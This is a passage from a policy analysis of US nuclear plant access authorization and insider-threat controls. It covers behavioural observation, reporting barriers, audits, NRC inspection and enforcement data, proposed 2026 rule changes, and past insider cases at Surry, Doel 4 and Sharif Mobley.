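Behavioral observation is harder when observers don't know how a person normally behaves. The technician noticed the mechanic's temper because she had known him for three years. The NRC study raises this problem for construction sites, where workers come and go quickly and supervisors have little time to learn what is normal for them. It suggests more observation as one way to make up for the few random drug tests that short-term workers face. At a 50 percent annual rate with weekly draws, someone on site for 10 weeks has only about a 9 percent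 chance of being selected. But short stays also make changes in behavior harder to notice, so both controls are weaker for these workers. Contractors who come for a refueling outage are hard to observe for the same reason.

Workers who do notice something may assume that somebody else will report it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, calls this "social shirking" and argues that adding guards can make a site less secure if each relies on the others. The NRC study applies his argument to coworkers. It also repeats his example of the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, but later research found that the newspaper story of 38 witnesses failing to report it was badly exaggerated.

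Laboratory evidence supports the idea better. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in separate rooms hold a discussion over an intercom. One participant, whose voice was a recording, then appeared to have a seizure. The students believed either that they alone could hear it or that others could hear it too. The table shows how many sought help before the seizure ended. The last column shows the calculated chance that at least one of *n* people acts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, if each acts independently with probability *p*.

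| People thought to be listening | Chance that each one sought help | Chance that at least one would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

On these figures, someone is about as likely to help when there are five listeners as when there is one, because each listener in the larger group is less likely to act. Unlike the students in the experiment, plant workers have a legal duty to report and usually have days to think about it. They also have to report a colleague, whereas the students only had to help a stranger. The size of the effect may not carry over to a plant, but it is a good reason not to assume that a thousand observers provide a thousand chances of detection.

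Uncertainty also keeps people quiet, or leads them to tell the wrong person. The NRC study draws on the official review of the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, in which a student killed 32 people. Several people and departments had each known of disturbing incidents, but no one had all the information because officials wrongly believed that privacy law prohibited sharing it. The main failure came after people had noticed the problem, which supports the NRC's decision to send every report to one official. The case is weaker evidence about prediction, because warning signs are easy to see once the outcome is known, and the review did not count the students who showed similar signs and never hurt anyone.

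Loyalty discourages reporting more at a nuclear plant than in most workplaces, because the technician knows that her report could end the mechanic's career in the industry. She may prefer to talk to him first, which could help if he is exhausted or drinking, but would warn him if he were planning something. A company can make reporting easier by responding mildly to minor problems. North Dakota State University, for example, promises not to penalize employees who seek help before a problem affects their work. Workers are probably more willing to report a problem early if they expect the report to lead to counseling.

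The NRC study singles out new employees, apprentices and interns as more affected by fear of reprisal, and advises managers to make clear that they will not tolerate bullying or retaliation against people who report. Contractors have another reason to hesitate to report if they depend on the plant to invite them back for the next outage. A hotline, which Resner lists as part of a program, helps workers who don't trust their supervisor. The licensee may also withhold a source's name from a worker who has lost access, but a worker in a crew of six can probably guess who it was.

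These explanations are plausible, but the study does not measure how much each one matters at nuclear plants. A licensee could find out more by anonymously asking workers whether they had seen something worrying in the past year, whether they had reported it, and if not, why not.

### Mistaken reports, bias and dissent

A broader duty to report will produce more reports about people who pose no threat. Most for-cause tests find no violation, even though the signs of drug and alcohol use are relatively clear. Reports about possible sabotage must be wrong far more often. The NRC study acknowledges that observation is more likely than drug testing to produce false positives, and raises the question of whether companies should keep records of unfounded reports. An official needs old reports to see a pattern, but a worker with two unfounded reports on file may look suspicious when a third arrives.

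A worker could file a malicious report against a rival, a former partner or a demanding supervisor. North Dakota State University tells managers to consider the reporter's relationship to the employee, the reporter's possible motives, and how the reporter learned of the problem. Section 73.56 has no comparable test, but it does not prevent a reviewing official from asking the same questions. A grudge alone is not a good reason to dismiss a report, since people with grudges sometimes notice real problems.

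Observers can be biased without malice. They are told to look for what is unusual, and a person may seem unusual because of an accent, a religion, a disability or a habit of eating lunch alone. If trainers describe isolation as a sign of terrorism, shy people will attract more suspicion. Profiling by origin also misses real attackers. The NRC study cites the deadliest attack on Israel's main airport, which Japanese gunmen carried out in 1972. Reports that describe specific actions are easier to check for bias than reports that someone seems strange.

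Political views are a particular problem. Resner lists anti-government views and social media posts among the things to look for. Violent threats deserve attention, but many people who dislike the government have no wish to damage a reactor. The paragraph on behavioral observation has no equivalent to the First Amendment limit on the use of criminal records.

The most serious safety risk is that managers treat dissent as a warning sign. The Energy Department's list of reliability concerns includes hostility toward authority and failure to comply with work directives, and Resner's includes the "disgruntled employee." An engineer who believes a repair is unsafe, refuses to approve it and argues with a manager could fit all three descriptions. Whether the manager reported the engineer in good faith or to get rid of a critic, the reviewing official would have to reassess the engineer's access.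 Employees who saw this would be less likely to raise safety concerns, and the plant needs those warnings much more often than it needs protection from saboteurs.

Section 211 of the federal Energy Reorganization Act and the NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.7 prohibit employers from firing or otherwise punishing workers for raising nuclear safety concerns. Workers can take a concern directly to the NRC, and can complain to the Department of Labor if their employer retaliates. The same law probably protects many people who report a coworker's dangerous conduct. But employers can still act against someone for a legitimate reason, so disputes usually depend on the employer's motive. A retaliatory motive is hard to prove when the employer can cite a security duty and a psychologist's opinion.

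As a simple safeguard, the reviewing official could check whether the person in a report has recently raised a safety concern. If so, someone outside that person's chain of command should review the case before the company makes a final decision. This would make it harder for a manager to turn a technical disagreement into a question of trustworthiness, and the company could still temporarily withdraw access when there is real danger.

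### The lighter program for lower-risk plants

The lighter rules that came with Part 53 in March 2026 include a simpler form of observation, set out in section 73.120 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. People with access must still report behavior that could pose an unreasonable risk, and the licensee must still tell them to report their own arrests. But the section doesn't require an examination or refresher course in behavioral observation, or a psychological assessment. Licensees update criminal records every 10 years.

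Observation under section 73.120 must be visual, either in person or by video. NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the guidance for these plants, says that people should lose their authorization if nobody can assess them either way, until someone can. Video makes sense for a small reactor with staff in several places, but it is a limited substitute for daily contact because a supervisor on a call cannot smell alcohol or see an employee wandering into the wrong room.

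The 2026 proposed rule would open this program to plants licensed under the older routes, Parts 50 and 52. To qualify, a plant would have to show that attackers could not achieve any "target set," a combination of equipment and operator actions whose defeat would cause a serious release of radiation. It would have to show this without counting on operators, alarms or armed guards. Today's large reactors rely on all of these, so few if any are likely to qualify.

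Qualifying plants could replace full observation training with brief guidance similar to the Department of Homeland Security's campaign "If you see something, say something." The NRC justifies this on the grounds that a person could do less harm at such a plant. That reasoning is sound for sabotage, and there is little evidence that the full course helps workers detect saboteurs. But the slogan leaves out what to look for and what happens after someone speaks up. A single page with examples, names and phone numbers would help with both and cost almost nothing.

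### The proposal to drop most annual reviews

At plants that remain under section 73.56, the 2026 proposal would keep the yearly refresher in behavioral observation. Workers there would still need a course or examination each year, so moving fitness-for-duty refreshers to every two years would save little time for a licensee that teaches both subjects together.

The larger change would limit the annual supervisory review to workers whose supervisors don't see them enough to form "an informed and reasonable opinion" of their behavior and reliability. The NRC considers the review redundant for everyone else, because their supervisors already watch them and must report any concern when it arises. It gives no figures on how often annual reviews reveal a problem.

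The agency may be right that many reviews have become a formality. A supervisor with 20 workers and a deadline may mark every form "no concerns" in half an hour. But the proposed wording only requires the supervisor to have enough contact to form an opinion, not to form one, write it down or send it to anyone. At present, a worker without a review loses access, so the licensee has a strong reason to make sure someone has thought about each person at least once a year.

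A supervisor may notice a slow change, such as growing isolation or more frequent absences, that never seems serious enough to report on any particular day. The annual written review gives the supervisor an occasion to mention it. Psychologists who reassess people in sensitive jobs also use the review, and without it they would rely more on what the worker chooses to tell them.

The proposal would also have the odd result that plants where sabotage could do the least harm would review everyone yearly, while most workers at large reactors would have no yearly review. Section 73.120 requires the reviewing official at those lower-risk plants to review every person's access each year, and the proposed rule would keep that requirement. The NRC guidance asks the immediate supervisor to contribute a review of the person's behavior. If the form takes too long, the NRC could shorten it to a single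 question about whether the worker's behavior has changed, but still require someone to answer it.

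## Company audits, NRC inspection and enforcement

The supervisor's review, the psychologist's opinion and the reviewing official's decision all come from people the licensee employs or pays. To check their work, the NRC requires the licensee to screen the people who do the vetting, have independent auditors examine the program, and correct any problems the auditors find. NRC inspectors also examine each plant's program every three years.

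### Vetting the vetters

The reviewing official has to trust an investigator's notes from calls to the pipefitter's former employers, so paragraph (k) of section 73.56 requires licensees to establish that investigators are trustworthy. Investigators from outside firms need only pass a shorter list of checks, which includes a local criminal history search. Psychologists, staff who evaluate applications and managers of the personnel files must either belong to an access authorization program or pass most of the background investigation, a psychological assessment and a local criminal history check.

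These checks could keep out a screener with a local fraud conviction, but they might miss a conviction from another state. They also do little to stop an investigator with too many files and a deadline from writing up a phone call that never took place, which is a more ordinary danger. The file would look complete to the reviewing official, but an auditor could catch the fabrication by calling some of the employers and references listed in it.

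### Audits by the licensee

Under paragraph (n), a licensee must have its entire access authorization program audited about every 24 months. Vetting services from contractors who work off site or without the licensee's daily supervision must be audited every 12 months. Contracts with these contractors must let the licensee audit them at any time, with or without notice, and take away copies of their documents.

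The auditors must be independent of the program's managers and the people who run it, and at least one must have practical experience with such programs. They may be employees of the licensee. An auditor from the quality department does not report to the head of access authorization, but both work for a company that loses money when an outage runs late.

The audit report goes to senior management and must identify each problem and its cause. The licensee enters the results in its corrective action program, the plant's system for recording problems and tracking corrections. If necessary, the auditors return to check whether the corrections worked.

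Licensees may audit a contractor jointly or accept another licensee's audit, as long as it covers the services they buy. This spares a screening firm that serves many plants from hosting a separate audit team from each, but it also means that many companies can rely on one poor audit. *Helping Access Authorization personnel do their best work better*, by the screening firm Day & Zimmermann, advertises 14 years without a finding in an NEI audit. The firm may be very good, but undemanding audits would produce the same record. Customers could tell the difference if the auditors published how many files they checked and how many calls they repeated.

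### How industry guidance becomes common practice

Section 73.56 leaves many practical questions open, such as whether someone must supervise the written psychological test. NEI's guideline, NEI 03-01, answers many of them. The NRC has endorsed it, so a licensee that follows it knows in advance that the agency accepts its method. A licensee may propose another method to the NRC, but licensees agree to follow NEI 03-01 as a condition of using the shared database. According to NEI, the guideline also incorporates the NRC's regulatory guide on insider mitigation programs, so a plant can use one document for both access authorization and insider mitigation.

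The guideline has also influenced inspections. The NRC's *Access Authorization for Decommissioning Nuclear Power Reactors* (2020), a procedure for inspecting permanently closed plants, lists a section of NEI 03-01 beside most of the regulatory paragraphs. For example, the regulation requires training that helps workers detect threats, but it doesn't name any signs to look for. Under the procedure, inspectors check that the training covers unusual interest in security, or in operations outside a person's normal work, which is one of the guideline's examples.

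The procedure for operating plants gives inspectors a less specific standard for observer training than the one for closed plants. The NRC removed all references to NEI documents from it in 2018 because two large plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, had left the trade association. The current version, the NRC's *Access Authorization* (2023), only has inspectors confirm that the observation program equips people to recognize conduct that could harm the plant's safety or security, and it gives no examples of such conduct. The NRC could fix this by writing the examples into the procedure itself, without citing NEI.

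NEI also represents the companies that must follow its guideline, and it has petitioned the NRC to change the access rules. It knows better than the agency which procedures work during an outage, but its members benefit from cheaper procedures. The NRC's review before endorsement is the main protection against a guideline that is too lax.

### What NRC inspectors sample

The NRC procedure for operating plants divides its requirements into three tiers. An inspector must complete all 20 in the first tier, which takes about 19 hours. The target is a total of 30, including six from the second tier and four from the third, which takes about 25 hours in all. Over the three-year cycle, that averages roughly one working day per year at each site.

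The first tier covers most of the steps in granting access:

- identity, employment, credit and FBI checks
- psychological tests, and interviews when a score crosses a threshold
- the reviewing official's evaluation of the whole file
- repeat checks and annual supervisory reviews
- the list of people allowed into vital areas
- the sharing of denials and other unfavorable information with other plants

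Inspectors compare the licensee's written procedures with its records and practices. They read a sample of access decisions, particularly those that required weighing unfavorable information, but the inspection procedure does not set a minimum number of files. It lists three things to look for: workers who kept their access after failing to report an arrest, workers who kept or regained it after a positive drug or alcohol test, and the rate at which colleagues' concerns lead to referrals for anything other than suspected alcohol abuse. These are good choices because a company under pressure to keep a skilled worker would be most tempted to bend the rules in the first two situations, and a very low referral rate may mean that people have stopped reporting.

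The lesson plans for behavioral observation are in the second tier, and the results of the licensee's own audits are in the third. A minimum inspection can omit both, although inspectors may read the audits while preparing. If inspectors cover the third tier, they check that the audit report reached management and that its findings entered the corrective action program. Inspectors examine new and restarting plants more closely. The NRC's *Access Authorization* (2024), the procedure for those plants, requires inspectors to complete all 36 items, which takes about 32 hours on site.

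Such an inspection can readily reveal a missing interview, a late criminal record update or an unvetted screener, but it is much less likely to reveal a bad judgment. Section 73.56 leaves the weighing of evidence to the reviewing official, so an inspector who disagrees with a decision may have no violation to cite if the official considered everything in the file.

### How the NRC grades and punishes a finding

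The NRC rates the significance of most security findings at power plants by color. Green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. After a green finding, the licensee corrects the problem and the NRC takes no further action. More serious findings can lead to extra inspections and, at the extreme, an order to shut the plant.

The NRC uses a second scale, from Severity Level IV (least serious) to Severity Level I (most serious), for violations that were willful, had actual consequences or obstructed its oversight. It can respond with a notice of violation, a fine, or an order that changes, suspends or revokes the license.

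Inspectors rarely use the higher grades. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 lists 121 security findings at power plants: 115 were green, four were Severity Level IV, and two were more serious. The table compares access authorization with some other subjects, and one visit can cover several subjects.

| Subject of inspection, 2024 | Inspections completed | Findings | Findings per inspection |
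|---|---|---|---|
| Access authorization | 22 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Access control (gates, searches, badges) | 57 | 13 | 0.2 |
| Fitness for duty | 7 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Security training | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 27 | 56 | 2.1 |
| All security subjects | 285 | 121 | 0.4 |

Seven findings in 22 inspections could mean that licensees run their vetting programs well, or that a 25-hour review does not find much. The cybersecurity figure is a reason for caution. Those inspections joined the regular program only in 2022 and have produced the most findings every year since, but problems probably existed before inspectors began to look for them systematically.

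In 2024 the NRC staff also began to review whether inspectors could apply the method for grading security findings more consistently, and it had held four public meetings on the review by February 2025, according to the agency's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. If two regions grade the same lapse differently, the colors don't reliably show which plant has the weaker program.

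The overall ratings are even less informative about vetting. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025. That category combines safety and security, and a plant can be in it despite green findings on access authorization.

### Enforcement cases

The NRC does not publish the details of serious security findings because they could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the annual figures whether either of the two serious findings in 2024 involved vetting. The cases that do become public show only part of the NRC's enforcement.

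When Exelon deleted a worker's record to comply with an arbitrator, the NRC issued a violation without a formal citation. This response was mild but reasonable, because the company had conflicting legal obligations.

In the drug-testing cases at Watts Bar and FitzPatrick, the NRC cited the reactor operators as individuals. The company's own random test had exposed the Watts Bar operator, and the company had revoked his access before the NRC acted.

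None of these cases involved a licensee that had judged an untrustworthy person to be trustworthy. They are evidence that the NRC acts on violations of record-keeping and testing rules, but they do not show how often it challenges a reviewing official's judgment, or whether a company that rushed its decisions during an outage would pay a penalty large enough to matter.

### The Inspector General's audit of 2010

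The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) is the most detailed outside examination of the NRC's own role. The office is part of the NRC but audits it independently. Senator Charles Schumer and Congressman William Owens requested the review after the arrest of Sharif Mobley, who had worked at several plants. The public version has many redactions.

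The auditors worked from April to July 2010. They reviewed the regulations, the industry guidelines, the inspection procedure and access authorization files. They interviewed current and former NRC staff, inspectors from all four NRC regions, one licensee's access authorization manager and a background investigation contractor. They visited NRC headquarters, one regional office and the headquarters of Exelon's power business. These methods were suitable for finding gaps in the NRC's oversight, but they could not measure how many access decisions across the industry were wrong.

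The first finding concerned observer training. NRC inspectors told the auditors that the behavioral observation program was essentially meant to help workers recognize colleagues who were abusing substances. The training covered signs such as yawning, shaky hands, temper outbursts and refusal of social contact. The public version omits the list of what the training lacked, but the gap is clear from the full recommendation on the NRC Office of the Inspector General's website. The office recommended that the NRC advise the industry to include "behaviors associated with possible terrorist intent" in both initial and refresher training.

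The value of that advice depends on which behaviors the trainers choose. Research has found no visible traits that identify terrorists, so a list of personality types would mostly produce false reports. Examples of specific behavior, such as talking about attacking the plant or photographing security equipment, would be more useful.

Second, the auditors found that the NRC had no direct access to PADS, the industry's shared database of access records. Inspectors had to ask licensees, by phone or during a visit, to look people up, and one described reading the screen over an employee's shoulder. Most of the inspectors interviewed thought direct access would help. Without it, they could not study the data for trends and exceptions before a visit, and the auditors also questioned whether the information from licensees was valid and complete. They recommended that the NRC obtain direct access.

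The recommendation to give inspectors direct access to records was probably the most useful. Inspectors could pick files without warning and compare one plant's decisions with another's, and the licensee would no longer control what they see by retrieving the records for them.

The third finding was about terrorist watchlists. The NRC had a 2006 agreement with the Terrorist Screening Center, the FBI-run center that maintains the government's watchlist, to support the screening of people with access. The agency had planned to give the manager of its access authorization program written guidance but had never formally issued any. The Inspector General recommended formal procedures stating how often to screen people and how the NRC checks the quality of the screening. A person can be added to the watchlist years after getting access, and a single check at the start would miss that.

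The auditors also noted three weaknesses in background investigations but made no recommendations about them. Many former employers confirmed dates of employment but refused to discuss an applicant's performance for fear of a lawsuit. The law barred licensees from validating the Social Security numbers of all contractor employees through E-Verify, the government's system for checking whether new hires may work in the United States. The personal history form did not have to ask about foreign travel.

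NRC managers generally agreed with the findings in August 2010, and the agency had already made some first improvements after Mobley's arrest. Its later documents give a mixed picture of what followed:

- **Observer training:** The 2020 procedure for closed plants covers possible sabotage and unusual interest in security. The 2023 procedure for operating plants has no such examples.
- **PADS:** The 2023 procedure only has inspectors confirm that database records are "available for NRC review." That wording is compatible with direct access but does not require it.
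- **Watchlist screening:** The screening continues, and the 2026 proposed rule relies on licensees to keep sending access information to the center, now called the Threat Screening Center. How often the NRC has names checked is still not public.

### The licensee's conflict of interest

A licensee decides who is trustworthy, but it also loses money for every day that an outage runs late and every post it cannot fill. Those losses can tempt it to be lenient, though rejecting one contract pipefitter out of several hundred costs little, and a cautious official may deny access to a harmless person because nobody will blame the official for it. The temptation is much stronger with a licensed reactor operator, who takes years to train and may be hard to replace. The conflict of interest is therefore worst for the kind of employee who can do the most damage.

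Companies have a strong incentive to take security seriously in general, because sabotage could lose them a plant worth billions of dollars and their reputation. The incentive is weak in any particular case, because the chance that one doubtful applicant is a saboteur is tiny and the cost of a vacancy is certain. Federal law also limits a nuclear company's liability for an accident and spreads costs above its own insurance across all reactor operators, so others would bear part of the harm from one company's carelessness.

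Defenders can also point out that the NRC can suspend or revoke the company's license, which is worth far more to the company than keeping an outage on schedule. An employee who knows this has a good reason to refuse a manager who wants someone approved by Monday. However, almost all security findings are green and lead only to a correction. Given this record, a company will not expect to lose its license over a few lenient decisions, although deliberate falsification would be much riskier.

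Shared records give licensees a reason to watch one another and complain about careless approvals, because people approved at one plant may turn up at others. But all of these companies want workers cleared quickly during outage season. A plant that receives an already approved welder saves time and money, so it may not look hard for reasons to object.

Inspection is the best of these answers because NRC inspectors, unlike the company, do not need the welder's labor. But with about 25 hours every three years, they can examine only a small share of a large plant's decisions, and they mostly check whether the company followed its procedures.

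The NRC could test whether the conflict affects decisions by comparing how often officials approve people with similar records in the weeks before an outage and at quieter times. It could do the same for hard-to-replace employees and contractors. Higher approval rates when the plant was short of staff would be good evidence of pressure on reviewing officials. PADS holds at least part of the data for this, which is another argument for giving inspectors direct access.

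### The proposal for less frequent audits

The 2026 proposed rule would lengthen the interval between audits of a licensee's whole program from 24 to 36 months, and between audits of off-site contractors from 12 to 24 months. The table assumes that a problem can begin at any time and that the next audit always finds it, so the average delay before discovery is half the interval. The second assumption overstates how reliably audits find problems.

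| Program | Average delay now | Average delay under the proposal | Longest delay now | Longest delay under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee's whole program | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Off-site contractor | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The change for licensees is fairly easy to defend because supervisors and coworkers see the access staff every day, and the NRC also inspects every three years. The agency could reduce the risk further by asking licensees to schedule their audits midway between its inspections. Someone independent would then examine the program about every 18 months, rather than only once every three years if the audit and inspection fell in the same month.

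Doubling the interval for contractors is harder to justify. Nobody at the plant sees these investigators work, and several licensees may use the same files. A dishonest screener who completes 40 files a week could produce about 2,000 unreliable files in the current year between audits, and about 4,000 between audits two years apart. A longer interval would be more reasonable for firms with several clean audits, if the auditors had repeated a good number of the original calls.

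The NRC estimates that the whole rule would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, which it puts at about $45 million to $52 million a year. The estimate does not show how much of the savings would come from the longer audit intervals alone.

### The dispute over the NRC's independence

If companies audit themselves less often, more depends on the NRC's willingness to find fault with them. Its own oversight is also shrinking. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and Executive Order 14300 both require the agency to streamline inspections. In February 2026 the staff proposed changes to the reactor oversight program, including its security inspections, and the Commission approved many of them. Most were due to take effect on July 1, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2025.

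The NRC's security findings at power plants and the two facilities that process highly enriched uranium had already fallen from 123 in 180 inspections in 2024 to 64 in 162 inspections in 2025. A lapse in government funding interrupted the 2025 inspections, but that explains only a small part of the drop, because 162 inspections at the 2024 rate would have produced about 111 findings. The NRC attributes much of the decline to fewer findings on cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and some of it to a shift toward inspections that concentrate on the greatest risks. Licensees may have improved, inspectors may have become more selective, or both.

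Critics worry that political pressure will make the NRC more lenient. Executive Order 14215, from February 2025, brought major rules from independent agencies under White House review, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. Supporters of the changes say that elected officials should be able to direct a regulator, and that the NRC had spent too much effort on trivial problems. Nearly all security findings are graded as having very low significance, which gives the second argument some support. But the NRC assigns those grades itself, so they cannot confirm that the problems were minor.

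The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, is one of the NRC's best-known critics on security. Its criticism is mainly about the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. The NRC runs two of these exercises at each plant in every three-year cycle, and is replacing one of them with closer inspection of exercises that the licensee runs. Letting a company test its own guards raises a conflict of interest similar to the one in vetting. However, how well a guard force performs in a mock attack doesn't show whether the reviewing official made sound decisions.

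## Insider incidents and the limits placed on trusted workers

NRC inspectors can tell whether a licensee followed its vetting procedures, but only a worker's later conduct can show that the licensee approved the wrong person. The public record has few such cases. At the Surry plant in Virginia in 1979 and the Doel plant in Belgium in 2014, someone with authorized access deliberately damaged equipment. By contrast, nobody has linked Sharif Mobley, whose arrest led to the Inspector General's audit, to any harm at the plants where he worked.

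### Damage to fuel at Surry in 1979

On May 7, 1979, Virginia Electric and Power Company staff inspecting new fuel for Surry's second reactor found that someone had tampered with the plastic liners on 62 of the 64 fuel assemblies and poured a white crystalline substance onto them. A preliminary analysis identified it as sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). The fuel had never been in a reactor, so it posed little radiation hazard. A company vice president said the damage was very slight, if any, and that cleanup might take no more than two weeks (NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant*).

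The fuel building was locked and alarmed, and it opened only with specially coded cards, which the company gave to employees and contractors who had passed its background screening. In June two employees, William Kuykendall and James Merrill, surrendered to the county authorities. Both were training to be reactor operators, and Resner notes that one had served in the Navy's nuclear program. They said at a press conference that they had done the damage to dramatize safety problems at the plant. The NRC investigated and refuted most of their claims, according to The Texas Observer (1981).

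At the trial in October, the judge threw out the charges of conspiracy, breaking and entering, and misdemeanor damage. The main reason, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12A, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979), was that the company had authorized both men to enter vital areas without an escort. The jury convicted them of intentionally damaging a facility that supplies electricity and gave each two years in prison, the minimum sentence.

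Section 73.56 did not exist until 1991, so the company did not yet have to meet its requirements for psychological assessment, behavioral observation and repeat checks. Most of these probably would not have stopped the two men. A Navy veteran training as an operator is close to an ideal applicant on paper, and a drug test would not have revealed a grievance. A clinical interview might have revealed their frustration, though probably not their plan.

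Coworkers had a better chance of noticing a warning sign, if either man had talked about taking action and not only complained about safety. A routine inspection revealed the damage before anyone loaded the fuel into the reactor.

### The turbine at Doel 4 in 2014

On August 5, 2014, the Doel 4 reactor in northern Belgium shut down automatically because its steam turbine had lost its lubricating oil. About 65,000 liters had drained away in 37 minutes (VRT NWS, *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*). The plant's operator, Electrabel, found that the oil had escaped through an open, undamaged valve (World Nuclear News, *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*). Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC, saw strong indications that someone had opened the drain deliberately and without instructions (World Nuclear News, *Restart of Doel 4 brought forward*).

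FANC found that the sabotage did not affect the safety of workers or the public. The turbine drives the generator and lies outside the nuclear part of the plant, so this was not radiological sabotage. The reactor was offline for four and a half months, and Business Recorder put the repair at €30 million. Five years later, Galindo's *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* put it above €100 million. The two figures may not cover the same costs.

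Belgian prosecutors concluded that the culprit had to be an employee or subcontractor of Engie, Electrabel's parent company, because he needed access to the technical zone, and they thought he might have had help. In November 2019 they released a composite portrait of a man in dark clothes and glasses, but they still did not know who he was. His motive is also unknown. The head of Belgium's threat assessment agency said investigators were focusing on terrorism, but prosecutors would neither confirm it nor rule it out.

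US rules did not apply at Doel, where the Belgian state, rather than the company, vetted workers. According to *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales* (Dierick, 2015), FANC's director general, Jan Bens, told a parliamentary subcommittee that Belgium's National Security Authority checked every worker once every five years and issued the clearance needed to work in a nuclear plant. Bens said the sabotage proved that such a check cannot detect someone who becomes a threat between checks.

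The case is therefore a reason not to assume that government clearances would solve the problem of company vetting. Bens's explanation is only an inference, though. Until somebody identifies the culprit, nobody can say whether he turned against the plant after his last check or whether the check missed something already there. Nobody can say, either, whether a credit report, a psychological test or an alert colleague would have exposed him.

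FANC acted without waiting for an arrest. Bens explained that the regulator wanted to prevent a repeat by anyone, whereas prosecutors were trying to convict the person responsible. Electrabel had to add cameras, change its badge system and make extra checks that safety equipment was correctly set up. Fewer people could enter the area, and some who had worked there moved to other parts of the plant. FANC also extended the "four eyes" principle, under which people work in pairs and check each other, from certain sensitive operations to all sensitive operations.

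These measures had drawbacks. Having two people do one person's job exposes more staff to radiation, so Bens expected to review which operations really needed a pair. He was also cautious about removing people, because suspicion can be unjust and counterproductive. Some contract guards were suspended after the incident and returned within days, once it was clear that their work was unrelated to it.

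### Sharif Mobley and extremism discovered later

Mobley, a US citizen from Buena, New Jersey, worked as a laborer for nuclear contractors from 2002 to 2008. He mostly hauled materials and set up scaffolding, usually during refueling outages, according to AP's *Al-Qaida suspect from NJ worked at 6 nuke plants* (2010). The NRC Office of the Inspector General lists how long he spent at each site:

- 76 weeks at the neighboring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey
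- four weeks each at Peach Bottom and Limerick in Pennsylvania
- two weeks each at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Calvert Cliffs in Maryland

Mobley had unescorted access at all of the plants, but he did not have access to Safeguards Information or computer systems. Curt Jenkins, his union's business manager, said Mobley had "vital access" that let him into any area of the New Jersey plants, although guards stood at the most sensitive places.

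Mobley passed a criminal record check, drug tests, a psychological assessment and identity verification. The company that ran the New Jersey plants said he had met the requirements as recently as 2008 (NBC New York). When he started, the 1991 rule was in force, and workers could get temporary access before their screening was complete. An industry spokesman said that practice ended in 2003, and it is unclear whether Mobley ever got access that way. His later jobs came under the stricter order of January 2003. The 2009 rule came too late to affect him.

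In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him with ten other suspected members of al-Qaeda. The authorities later said he had shot a guard dead while trying to escape from a hospital. His parents denied that he was a terrorist. Neither Yemen nor the United States accused him of planning to attack a nuclear plant, and a federal source told NBC that investigators did not believe his work had taught him anything useful to terrorists.

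Officials first said that nothing he did at the plants had aroused suspicion. An industry investigation then found that he had told coworkers they were brothers in the union, but "if a Holy War comes, look out." He had also called non-Muslims infidels, and colleagues had seen unusual websites on his personal computer, including one showing a mushroom cloud. An employee who had known him since 2002 knew all this, but it became known more widely only after the arrest.

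There were also signs outside work. A former friend who served in the Army in Iraq said that in about 2006 Mobley had told him to get away and called him a "Muslim killer" (NBC Philadelphia's *NJ Terror Suspect Worked at Nuclear Power Plants*). The friend was recalling this about four years later, after the arrest was in the news, so his account deserves some caution. NRC managers told the auditors there was no evidence that Mobley had been radicalized before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek.

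The background check could not have caught him, since he apparently had no record to find. Jenkins told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "You have no way of knowing what somebody's thinking" (*Al Qaeda suspect had worked at nuke plants in NJ and Pa*, 2010). The psychological and drug tests were not designed to detect political violence. Behavioral observation was the only check that had evidence to use, and it failed because the coworker did not report what he or she knew.

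Mobley's remark about a holy war was close enough to a threat to justify a report, though his religious opinions alone would not have justified one. A reviewing official could then have interviewed him and asked other coworkers what they had seen. The remark might have turned out to be a bad joke, and it looks more alarming now than it did at the time.

A licensee's check against the government's terrorist watchlist might also have helped, but only if the government knew about Mobley before he left his last plant in 2008. A law enforcement official told AP that the government had learned about him before his arrest, without saying how long before.

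Belgium has had a similar case. A member of parliament told the subcommittee that a terrorism suspect from the group Sharia4Belgium had been an inspector for a certification firm, with access to the most protected zone of Doel 4 until 2012. The suspect was apparently Ilyas Boughalab. According to *Belgium steps up security at nuclear sites in wake of attacks*, he had access to some areas of the plant for three years as a subcontractor's technician, then left for Syria, where he died. He had been gone about two years when the turbine lost its oil, and he has no known link to the sabotage.

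Resner's slides mention a third case, that of Muhammad Youssef Abdulazeez, who was denied access to a plant in 2013 and killed five members of the US military in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2015. The slides do not give the reason for the denial, and the licensee may have rejected him for something unrelated to extremism, so the case is weak evidence that vetting can identify extremists.

The cases of Mobley and Boughalab show that people with violent sympathies can pass the checks, or develop those sympathies later, and keep their access for years. The cases do not show that either man tried to damage a plant, or how often such people would try. An assessment of how well the vetting works should include both cases, but counting them as sabotage attempts would exaggerate the threat.

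### How the insider mitigation program limits trusted workers

Since vetting will sometimes fail, the NRC requires each licensee to have an insider mitigation program, which combines access authorization, fitness for duty, cybersecurity and physical protection. The agency first required licensees to address the insider threat in an April 2003 order and put the requirement into section 73.55 of its regulations in 2009. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.77, *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), describes one acceptable way to meet the requirement, though licensees may choose another.

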